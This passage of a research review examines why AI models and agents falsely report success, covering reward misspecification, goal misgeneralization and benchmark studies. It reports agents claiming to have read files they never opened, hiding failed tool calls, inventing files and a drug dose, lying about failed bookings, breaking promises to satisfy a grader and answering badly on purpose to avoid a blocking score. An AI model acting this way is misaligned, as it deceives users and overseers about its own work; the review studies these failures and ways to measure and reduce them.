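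The gap between J_obs and J would vanish if the person knew exactly how the policy behaved and updated perfectly on that knowledge. A fixed reward model can't update this way. In the first example, if half of all runs succeed, 90% of "done" reports are true before training, so giving them extra reward is reasonable. After training, only 69% are true, but the reward model still adds the same b. Developers could collect new comparisons from the current policy, but this would help only if the raters could tell that "done" had become less reliable.

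Lang and colleagues also gave the learning algorithm a correct account of what the person saw and believed. This led to the truly best policy in three of four test cases. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors because the algorithm couldn't infer from the person's choices how much they disliked having errors hidden. A successful installation looked the same to the person whether or not the agent had arranged to suppress errors.

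### The same reward would favor a strategic policy

The formula can explain one-sided errors without strategy. It contains only the starting model's probabilities, the scores and β, none of which represents a belief, an aim or an expectation about the reader.

But the formula doesn't rule out strategy either. It gives how often the best policy writes each report, not how the policy produces it. One network might write "done" because its reports usually end that way, while another might infer that its grader can't see the log and write "done" to get a higher score. If both wrote the same reports equally often, they would get the same reward, and the objective would not favor either. In a similar point about honest behavior, Højmark and colleagues argue that a reward-seeking policy scores well if it correctly predicts what its grader rewards, so training can't penalize the strategy behind the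 score.

The strategic policy could even earn more reward than a habit. A habit can adapt to checks that depend on easily spotted cues, such as the type of task. But if the checks depend on details that take some reasoning to work out, such as whether a particular grader would open a particular file, a policy that reasons about its grader could find more false claims that would be rewarded. How often this happens depends on what the network learns most easily, which the mathematics doesn't determine.

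A model can therefore misreport 45% of its failures and 1.5% of its successes without scheming. This doesn't weaken other evidence of strategy, such as reasoning about the grader in the model's private notes.

### Rewarding false claims, or never testing for them

In the cases so far, the grader rewarded false claims. This is reward misspecification, in which the reward itself favors something the developers don't want. Exploiting such a reward is called specification gaming. But a model could learn to make false claims even if the grader never rewarded one. Suppose every training task was easy enough for the model to complete. It would always do the work and then truthfully report "done". A model that reports what happened and a model that reports "done" after every run would behave identically in training and get the same reward. They would differ only after training, on the first task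 they failed.

This is goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a failure that can occur even when the specification is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the standard example of a game-playing agent rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, reaching the end of the level coincided with collecting the coin, so the agent learned to go to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the problem can arise when situations that separate the two objectives appear only after training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes goal misgeneralization, where the specification allows more than one goal, from specification gaming, where the specification is incorrect.

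The word "goal" may be too strong for a reporting habit. Shah and colleagues describe a system that competently pursues an unintended goal, and a policy that ends every run with "done" might not be pursuing anything. But it would fail for the same reason, since training never included a case where the habit and honest reporting would produce different reports.

With a misspecified reward, failed runs appear in training and "done" gets b more reward on each of them, so the formula for the trained policy can predict how much false success should rise. If training contains no failed runs, the formula can't predict what the policy will report after one, because it covers only the requests that the policy was trained on. The policy's tendency to say "done" might carry over to failed runs completely, partly or not at all.

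Smyth and colleagues found coding agents that falsely claimed to have done a complete review. They consider both explanations but did not test which is right. They point out that completing a task takes more effort as it gets harder or more tedious, while claiming to have completed it still takes little. Under either explanation, false claims should be more common on hard tasks. The two explanations can also both hold, since a grader might reward false claims on a few coding tasks and the resulting habit might spread to tasks that were never part of training.

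Developers with access to training records could often tell the explanations apart by looking for failed runs that ended in a false claim and checking how the grader scored them. If many such runs outscored honest reports of failure, the reward was misspecified. If there were almost no such runs, the habit probably came from somewhere else, such as overgeneralizing from true claims or imitating the text the model first learned from.

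To fix a misspecified reward, developers need a grader that can see the record or catch more false claims. To fix misgeneralization, they need to add tasks that the policy sometimes fails, because a better grader would change nothing on tasks it always completes. If they added those tasks but kept a grader that couldn't see the outcome, false claims would start to earn b, and training would reward the behavior it had previously left to chance.

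## Has training been shown to produce false claims of success?

In several experiments, training led models to make false claims of success, but most of these experiments used small models and rewards that scored false claims highly. None of them trained a working agent against an ordinary reward model and then measured how it reported its own work. The best-known study that used ordinary reward models has serious faults, so it is weak evidence about normal preference training.

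### Wrong answers that people approve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could still spot the mistakes of two 7-billion-parameter models after preference training. In the question-answering task, QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, APPS, it wrote a Python program that had to pass about 34 tests.

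For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of answers to such questions and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

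People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. For question answering, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

| Task and reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
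| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose although the answers were hardly more accurate. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. Wen and colleagues also trained models using actual correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

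The study measured how convincing wrong answers were, not how often a model falsely claims success. On QuALITY, the model argued both before and after training that its answer was right, so it had little room to make more false claims. Training made its arguments more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. On APPS, the model submitted a program without reporting on it. After training, its wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests.

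### The 2026 reanalysis

The larger problem is how Wen and colleagues trained the models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code and found that the QuALITY reward models never saw the story. They scored each argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself. The code also cut the story off after about 480 tokens, so the policy saw little of it. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as insufficient to answer the question.

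The policy usually couldn't know the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognize it, so the main way to earn more reward was to argue more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the policy ended up giving the same answer letter about 98% of the time. The code for the programming task had a milder version of the fault. It cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

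Chandna and colleagues corrected and reran one experiment, question answering with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50% while reward increased.

They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing information, but another of their runs suggests otherwise. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as reward rose, so the new model or the new prompting must have removed part of the effect. They also didn't repeat the human evaluations, the programming experiment or the experiment with the task-specific reward model. Their result undermines the claim that ordinary preference training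 caused the increase in false approvals, but it doesn't show that the increase wasn't real.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because people with little time can't check a long text. They added that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full text of the story either. Chandna and colleagues responded that those judges had other aids for working out the truth, and that the original paper never mentioned the choice to limit information.

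The reply is partly persuasive here because a reward model that reads an agent's report without its log is in much the same position as one that reads an argument without the story. But the password-reset agent had the three failures in its log, while this policy usually lacked the facts it needed, so the experiment mostly shows what training does when neither the policy nor the grader can determine what is true.

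Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in commercial systems, through feedback from users rather than paid annotators.

### Training on users' satisfaction

An earlier experiment on user feedback, co-led by Carroll, produced false claims much closer to the password-reset report. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated users tended to rate the assistant badly when it mentioned the error.

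Before training, the model's behavior was almost entirely acceptable. Afterwards, it told users that failed bookings had succeeded, tried to talk them out of the trip, or carried on as if it had never attempted the booking. The first is a false claim of success about the model's own action, and it appeared because honest reports received less reward. The main weakness is that another small language model played the users, so the experiment can't measure how often real users would reward the same lie.

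The trained models could also look strategic. In a personal-advice setting, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior mainly in users who would reward it, even when only 2% of users would. When Williams and colleagues gave trained models a private scratchpad, some of the notes were consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often the reasoning had become distorted toward justifying whatever training had rewarded.

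*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates in both directions before and after training, which is rarer. In its simulated shop, a customer wants a product with a certain feature, and the assistant is told that the cheapest product has the feature, lacks it, or may or may not have it. The table shows what Llama-3-8B claimed before and after training for user satisfaction. The remaining answers expressed uncertainty.

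| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after | Denied the feature, before | Denied the feature, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

Before training, the model falsely said a feature was present about three times as often as it falsely said one was missing. After training, the ratio was 57 to 1. False claims that a feature was present became much more common and false denials became rarer, as the formula for the trained policy predicts when a grader gives extra reward for good news.

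The published figures only roughly fit a fixed bonus for claiming that the product has the feature, which would multiply the odds of that claim equally in every row. The odds rose about 16-fold when the feature was missing, 21-fold when it was unknown and only 6-fold when it was present. Users may have rewarded a positive claim more in some cases than in others, or training may have stopped before reaching the optimum. These claims are also about a product, so they aren't self-favoring errors in the strict sense.

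Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that after training, its claims no longer matched those estimates. This is a fairly crude measure of belief, but it suggests that the model still had the information and had stopped reporting it.

Collecting ratings later can weaken the incentive to make false claims, because a customer who has received the wrong product has a reason to mark down the claim that sold it. *RLHS* (2025) tested a training method for AI advisers in which evaluators see a simulation of the advice's consequences before rating it. In simulations of three advisory tasks and in experiments with people, it found that users ended up better off than with immediate ratings and were still highly satisfied.

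### When a bluff pays more than an honest attempt

Bottman and Oblomkov tested how large the reward for a false claim must be before training favors it. In their main example, a model has to decide whether a Python function is correct. If it answers CORRECT, it receives a reward of b whether or not the function works. If it answers BUGGY, it must also give an input on which the function fails, and it receives r if a program confirms the failure. One function was meant to find a term of an arithmetic progression but subtracted 2 where it should have subtracted 1, so on one input it returned 7 instead of 9.

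On a buggy function, CORRECT is a bluff that always pays. An honest attempt pays only if the model finds a working input, which it does with probability p. Training should therefore favor honesty when

$$\frac{p\,r}{b}>1$$

One of the models began with p = 0.735. If r = 1 and b = 0.8, an honest attempt receives an average reward of 0.735, so the ratio is 0.92 and bluffing receives more. If b falls to 0.5, the ratio is 1.47 and honest attempts receive more. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same request. In a group of four bluffs and four honest attempts with b = 0.8, the bluffs score about 0.03 above the group average and the honest attempts score, on average, about 0.03 below it, so each update makes bluffing slightly more likely.

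Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold on code, grade-school math and Datalog puzzles, in which the model decides whether a statement follows from some facts and rules. In the puzzles, the unchecked claim was that a statement could be derived. In the table, "collapsed" means the model gave the honest verdict in at most 20% of the relevant cases at the end of the run, and "survived" means it did so in at least 60%. Two of the puzzle models had extra training beforehand that rewarded only answers with valid proof.

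| Setting | Starting p | All runs collapsed at a ratio of | All runs survived at a ratio of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Puzzles, two-step proofs, extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Puzzles, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Puzzles, three-step proofs, extra training | 0.77 | None found | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen model | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi model | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
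| Math, with the option to abstain | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. Some runs with ratios slightly below 1 survived because practice made honest attempts more successful. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov compared a checker, which rewarded only valid attempts, with a lottery, which rewarded random attempts at a rate equal to the model's starting success rate. Both gave the same average reward at first, but only the checker rewarded improvement. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, five of the checker runs survived, two were undecided and two collapsed. All nine lottery runs collapsed.

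In the math setting, a model collapsed in the opposite direction, claiming ignorance even on problems it could have solved. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ. With a success rate of 0.701, answering has a positive average reward only if λ is below 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. Above that, "I don't know" earns more on average. The same mechanism can therefore produce false claims of ignorance as easily as false claims of success, depending on which unchecked claim the reward favors.

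Raising the reward for honesty too far also causes errors. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct at the end of training, down from 80% and 74%. They had learned to report bugs that weren't there. Developers who reward honest reports of failure also need to check how models report success, or they may replace overclaims with underclaims.

The timing of the reward also matters. Just above the threshold, the code models at first became much less honest, because training on correct programs taught them to answer CORRECT and they began giving the same answer for buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a large reward for honest attempts and reducing it once the model has improved. On the harder puzzles, three runs on this schedule ended 78% to 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for runs that had the lower reward from the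 start.

### What the collapsed models still represented

A model that bluffs may have lost the ability to tell true from false, or it may have kept that ability but stopped using it in its answers. Bottman and Oblomkov investigated this on the easier puzzles with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They fitted the probe before training, then applied it unchanged to ten models whose honesty had collapsed.

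The old probe still ranked derivable statements above underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the scores of underivable statements had risen, so at its original cutoff the probe classified 55% to 98% of them as derivable, much as the models now did. A developer who used the probe as a lie detector without adjusting the cutoff would have missed many of the bluffs.

The experiment is the clearest demonstration that rewarding an unchecked claim can cause a model to make it falsely. But a program assigned the rewards, and the researchers deliberately rewarded bluffs. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and most of the thresholds in the table rest on one or two runs at each end. A reward model trained on human preferences has no explicit b, and the extra score it gives to "done" may vary with the wording and the task, so applying the threshold to such graders is an inference.

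### When the reward ignores the report

A model can also start making false claims when its reward does not depend on what it reports. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. A program checked only the arithmetic, not what the model said about its success. Most of the models had first learned from examples to admit failure.

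Across 20 runs of the same training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended up admitting between 26% and 90% of its failures to solve a puzzle. The starting model admitted 68%, and ten runs ended above that rate and ten below it. The share of puzzles solved varied only from 34% to 49%. When the trained models didn't admit a failure, they either said nothing or falsely claimed success. They falsely claimed success after 9% to 28% of failures in these runs, and after 2% to 59% across 19 runs with a 7-billion-parameter model.

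The admission rate ranged from 19% to 85% when Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer divided up its calculations, which should make no difference in exact arithmetic. Use of a meaningless phrase, "Thanks for the question," was just as unstable when nothing in training determined when to use it. Once the researchers tied the phrase to an explicit cue, the model used it correctly in nearly every run. The instability therefore seems to affect any habit that training doesn't clearly tie to a cue, although smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models didn't show such large differences.

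Chance drift during training is another possible cause of the password-reset report. A developer usually releases one model from one training run, and that model could overclaim heavily by chance even if its grader had no bias. Drift is a poor explanation if many independently trained models overclaim, because some of them should have drifted toward candor, whereas a grading bias would push them all toward overclaiming.

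Drift is also easier to limit. Feng and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the starting model on failed but correctly formatted answers. With the larger model, this cut false success claims from 27% to 14% of failures and silence from 21% to 2%. But the penalty preserves the starting model's behavior, so it would help little if that model already made false claims.

### OpenAI's explanation for o3

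OpenAI attributes its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, according to Smyth and colleagues. OpenAI can inspect how its graders scored those attempts, so its explanation deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But it is still an explanation after the fact. A controlled test would train the same model with and without the faulty graders.

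Even if the diagnosis is right, o3 may have learned more than a reporting habit. Højmark and colleagues took an early and a late version of o3 from a training run without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents to change what they believed about their grader. Some documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while others implied the reverse. The researchers then gave the copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

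The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%. A habit unaffected by beliefs about the grader would not have produced such a large difference. The result concerns broken promises rather than false reports, but it makes it harder to assume that o3's false claims were only a trained reporting bias.

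If graders reward the appearance of success, one remedy is to include training tasks that the model can't complete and reward it for saying so. But the math experiment shows a risk that the model may learn to give up if the reward for admitting failure is too high and the grader can't tell an impossible task from a difficult one.

### Paying for an honest confession

OpenAI has tried to avoid this trade-off by rewarding honesty separately. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a confession, which lists the instructions it should have followed and whether it followed them. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep its reward for cheating and get another for admitting it.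 Leng and colleagues' corrected rewards instead changed how much the answer itself was rewarded for stating high confidence.

On tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The total includes cases where the model behaved well, so the share of misbehavior it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth.

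One of OpenAI's experiments also shows how a grader's weakness can lead to false claims. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the grader was a weak language model that was bad at counting. The policy learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences even when the count was wrong. As training went on, the grader missed more of the failures. Like the password-reset report, the annotation is a claim of success made to a grader that can't reliably check it.

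The confessions became more honest during the same training, although the same weak model graded them. By the end, they reported nearly all of the policy's failures. Where the model could identify the error when asked, ignorance of the word counts can't explain the false annotations. The experiment also shows that a model can keep making a rewarded false claim in one place while learning to correct it in another.

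Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this with a comparison much like Bottman and Oblomkov's. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a cheat, so cheating earns more reward on average. When the model is then asked to confess, denying the cheat might also fool the grader half the time. But an honest confession can point to the exact line that cheats, which is easy to verify. Confessing honestly earns more reward on average than denying the cheat if the grader accepts the honest confession more than half the time.

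The argument is weaker when the model claims that it did nothing wrong. To check that claim, the grader has to search the whole answer for faults, which may be as hard as grading the answer itself. A more capable model might learn which faults the grader never finds and confess only to the others. OpenAI's results don't show this. The company reports that most missed confessions came from confusion about the instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

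Barak and colleagues later compared the same model before and after confession training. They found that training made it more likely to say outright that its bad behavior had broken an instruction. Before training, it had more often said it was unsure. Results appeared to get worse on one test, in which the model deliberately answered badly to avoid a score that would have blocked its release. It usually admitted giving wrong answers but didn't state the motive.

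A confession leaves the original report unchanged. The developer who asked for the password reset would still read that the feature was finished, and would learn about the three failures only if they or an automated system requested the confession. But training models to make honest admissions may also affect cases the training didn't cover. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) found that models trained to admit simple mistakes also became more willing to admit hidden objectives when questioned. Those objectives came from instructions in the prompt, and the models had only weak incentives to conceal them, so the method may work less well on a habit that training had rewarded.

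## How often do working agents overstate what they did?

Working agents overstated what they did in more than half of the runs on some tests and in fewer than 1 in 100 on others. The high rates come from tasks that were long, tedious or impossible. Almost all of these tests count only overclaims, so they show that false reports can be common but not how much more often agents overclaim than underclaim.

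### Claiming to have read every file

Redwood Research's essay described agents that skip parts of large tasks and then claim to have finished. Smyth and colleagues built a benchmark, OverclaimBench, to measure how often this happens on tasks that an agent could complete. The agent reviews a set of files and writes a one-page brief, and the prompt asks it to explain how it scoped the review. There are five scenarios:

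- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of a company's cloud configuration (100 files)
- a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files)
- a check of mathematical proofs before sign-off (240 files)
- a planning brief based on a software team's backlog (519 files)

The researchers used each run's log to work out which files the agent had seen. They counted a file as touched if the agent saw at least one line that appeared in no other file. This rule is generous because a single search result could make a file of several hundred lines count as touched. For runs that missed at least one file, an LLM judge compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and decided whether the agent had claimed full coverage, did not mention the gap, or admitted it.

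Twelve models produced 1,140 runs, and in 774 of these (67.9%) the agent left at least one file untouched. Agents claimed full coverage in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. The last three columns of the table are shares of each model's incomplete runs.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed full coverage | Left the gap out | Admitted the gap |
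|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
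| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Each model had 100 runs except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three reviews of code and had 40.

Smyth and colleagues count both false claims and undisclosed gaps as misleading. By that measure, every model misled the user in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. But a report can omit a gap without stating anything false. For example, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had listed and compiled all 221 modules of the payments service but didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them. Only explicit false claims are self-favoring errors in the strict sense, so 52.8% is the more relevant figure here.

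Some of the explicit claims were far from true. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 left 46 of the 221 modules unopened and said that it had read them all, "not a sample." Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so most of these claims can't be the result of overlooking a file or two.

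The benchmark counts a file as read if the agent saw at least one line of it, so it misses some overclaims. GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 files, and the benchmark counted that as full coverage, although the model saw only 57% of the lines in the proofs. Among runs that saw at least part of every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines.

When the researchers had the judge assess each incomplete run eight times, it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of the runs. When its verdicts differed, it was usually over whether the agent had claimed full coverage or only failed to mention the gap.

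A bigger limitation is how the researchers chose the tasks. They developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer. They also used large, nested sets of files with scattered evidence, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. The rates therefore apply to demanding reviews, not to agents' work in general.

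### What the false claims concealed

Each scenario contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4%. Agents that didn't mention the gap in their coverage missed 42.0%.

Agents that admitted the gap missed defects most often, at 76.8%, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were hardest to spot. The other comparisons also mix scenarios, so agents that made the false claim didn't necessarily do worse work on any given task. Whether the agent had seen the evidence mattered most. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all of the relevant lines had reached them and 1.8% of the time otherwise. An honest admission is still useful because the reader then knows to keep looking.

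Smyth and colleagues then tested whether sharing the work would help. In another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, they told half of the agents to hand parts of the review to subagents (additional agents that work for the main one) and the other half to work alone.

| | Working alone | Using subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete runs | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Claimed full coverage, share of incomplete runs | 60.5% | 50.3% |
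| Misleading, share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading, share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Agents with subagents would have given users fewer misleading reports, because more of their reviews were complete. But when a review was incomplete, these agents almost never admitted it, and admissions fell from 66 to 12.

The main agent may sometimes have believed its own report, since its only information may have come from its subagents. Smyth and colleagues note Anthropic's acknowledgment that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The incomplete runs in the two groups may also differ, since subagents presumably completed the easier reviews and left the harder ones unfinished.

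### When a tool fails

Agents also overclaim when a task is impossible. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks, each with a fault such as a broken tool or a missing file. The user's instructions never encouraged the agent to lie. An LLM judge counted cases where the agent neither reported the problem nor disclosed where its answer came from.

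| Problem | What the agent did | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-reading tool broken | Answered without reporting it | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| File lacks the answer | Answered without reporting it | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| File unreadable, similar file nearby | Used the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| No download tool | Hid the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
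| No download tool | Invented the file | 22.3% | 5–42.5% |
| File does not exist online | Hid the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |
| File does not exist online | Invented the file | 45.0% | 0–70% |

In one run, the log showed that the agent had found no dose for the drug Xarelto, but the agent then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. As in the password-reset case, the log contained the information needed for an honest report.

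GPT-5 hid the problem in 0% of tasks where the file did not exist online, which Guo and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's training against deception. It sometimes still wrote a substitute file, but it labeled the contents as synthetic. However, it hid the problem in 62.5% of tasks with a broken reading tool and 72.5% of those with no download tool.

OverclaimBench suggests a similar limit. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI had tried to reduce false claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Perhaps a model can learn to admit that it couldn't do something without learning to admit that it stopped early.

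Agents in Guo and colleagues' tests left failures unreported partly because many tasks required a set answer format, such as one option from a list, which left no obvious place to report a problem. When the researchers removed this requirement for three of the models with high rates, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but only lowered rates from between 64% and 83% to between 25% and 50%.

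Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, tested the report separately from the rest of the work. The model doesn't choose or run any tools. It gets a user's request and the record of a tool call that has already failed, and it has to reply. The researchers wrote 100 such tasks and gave them to six models under three sets of instructions:

- Baseline: be accurate and helpful.
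- Transparency: also disclose the limitation, and don't claim to have seen, checked or completed anything without support.
- Evidence contract: fill in four fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action.

With two replies per task, this gave 3,600 responses, which people then scored.

| | Baseline | Transparency | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
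| Invented details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful response | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The contract kept false success at 2% or below for every model. The plain instruction was less reliable, leaving rates of about 20% for two of the models. The contract changed the wording, rules and layout at once, so the experiment can't show which change helped. A required field for the limitation may matter a great deal, since a format without one did so much harm in Guo and colleagues' tests.

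The baseline error rate also varied widely with the kind of request. In the first three models tested, false success reached 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed options. It was also common when the user asked the model to conceal the failure, but close to zero when the request was neutral or merely urgent. The five kinds of request were equally common and the overall rate for these models was 28.5%, so the forced choices account for about 60% of the false successes.

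This is evidence against a habit of claiming success whatever happened, because such a habit should also appear when the request is neutral. But most of these tasks have a single step and a failure that is easy to see, so they might not reveal a habit that appears only at the end of a long job, when the failure is buried in a log.

### Figures from the developers

Developers report much lower rates when they look at all of a model's training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model's pre-release tests, including a classifier that flags training episodes in which the model's final report contradicts what it did. On tasks shared with earlier models, the classifier flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes and 0.59% of Claude Opus 4.6's.

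Anthropic's classifier flagged 0.20% of Claude Fable 5's training episodes, but the model falsely claimed full coverage in 39% of its OverclaimBench runs. These results can both be right, because Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases and training includes many tasks that the model completes. The classifier may also miss false claims about unread files, since catching them requires checking the report against everything the agent opened.

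Anthropic's data could help show whether graders reward false reports. The company measured how often Mythos 5.1 tried to cheat, such as by finding hidden answers, and how often cheating earned reward. On one large group of coding tasks, the model earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes. For false reports, Anthropic gives only how often they occurred, not how those episodes scored compared with honest reports of similar failures.

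OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on two honesty tests. On coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such behavior.

OpenAI also had both models continue 54,218 past internal coding tasks with simulated tools. A monitor flagged low-severity misbehavior in 13.6% of Astra's continuations and 19.5% of Sol's. This category includes other problems besides overclaiming success, so the rates are only a rough upper limit on the minor overclaims the monitor detected.

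A model that improves on particular tests may not improve in other situations. According to the news site Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents, was not encouraged to see specific kinds of misbehavior fall from high rates to almost zero in Astra. A steep fall could mean the model is more honest in general, or that training covered situations much like the tests. OpenAI says it built several of its alignment tests after training finished, which makes the second possibility less likely for those tests.

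Two sources that Smyth and colleagues cite suggest that agents also overstate their work outside tests designed to provoke it. In a 2026 risk report, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described agents that invented accomplishments or presented them misleadingly, and it found more cheating on its hardest tasks. Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.6% of the episodes in which an agent acted against the developer's wishes. That figure is a share of those episodes, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary session contains an inaccurate report.

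### Do the errors favor the agent?

These studies can't compare false claims of success with false claims of failure, because most of them gave agents no chance to make the second kind. Guo and colleagues define deception as

$$\Phi(R_f,g)>\Phi(\tau,g)$$

where g is the user's goal, τ is the log, R_f is the final report, and Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An underclaim would reverse the inequality, which requires a run that truly succeeded. The tasks ruled that out by design. Zhu and colleagues also used only failed tool calls, and they acknowledge that they would need successful ones to learn whether their contract makes agents report problems that don't exist. Bottman and Oblomkov's code models showed that this risk is real when they learned to report bugs in correct programs.

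OverclaimBench included 366 successful runs, in which the agent touched every file. But the researchers labeled these runs automatically and didn't have the judge check their reports for underclaims. For the two error rates to be equal, the agent would have had to falsely report skipping files in about 193 of those runs. That seems very unlikely, so the errors probably favor the agent. Having the same judge read the 366 reports would be an easy way to check.

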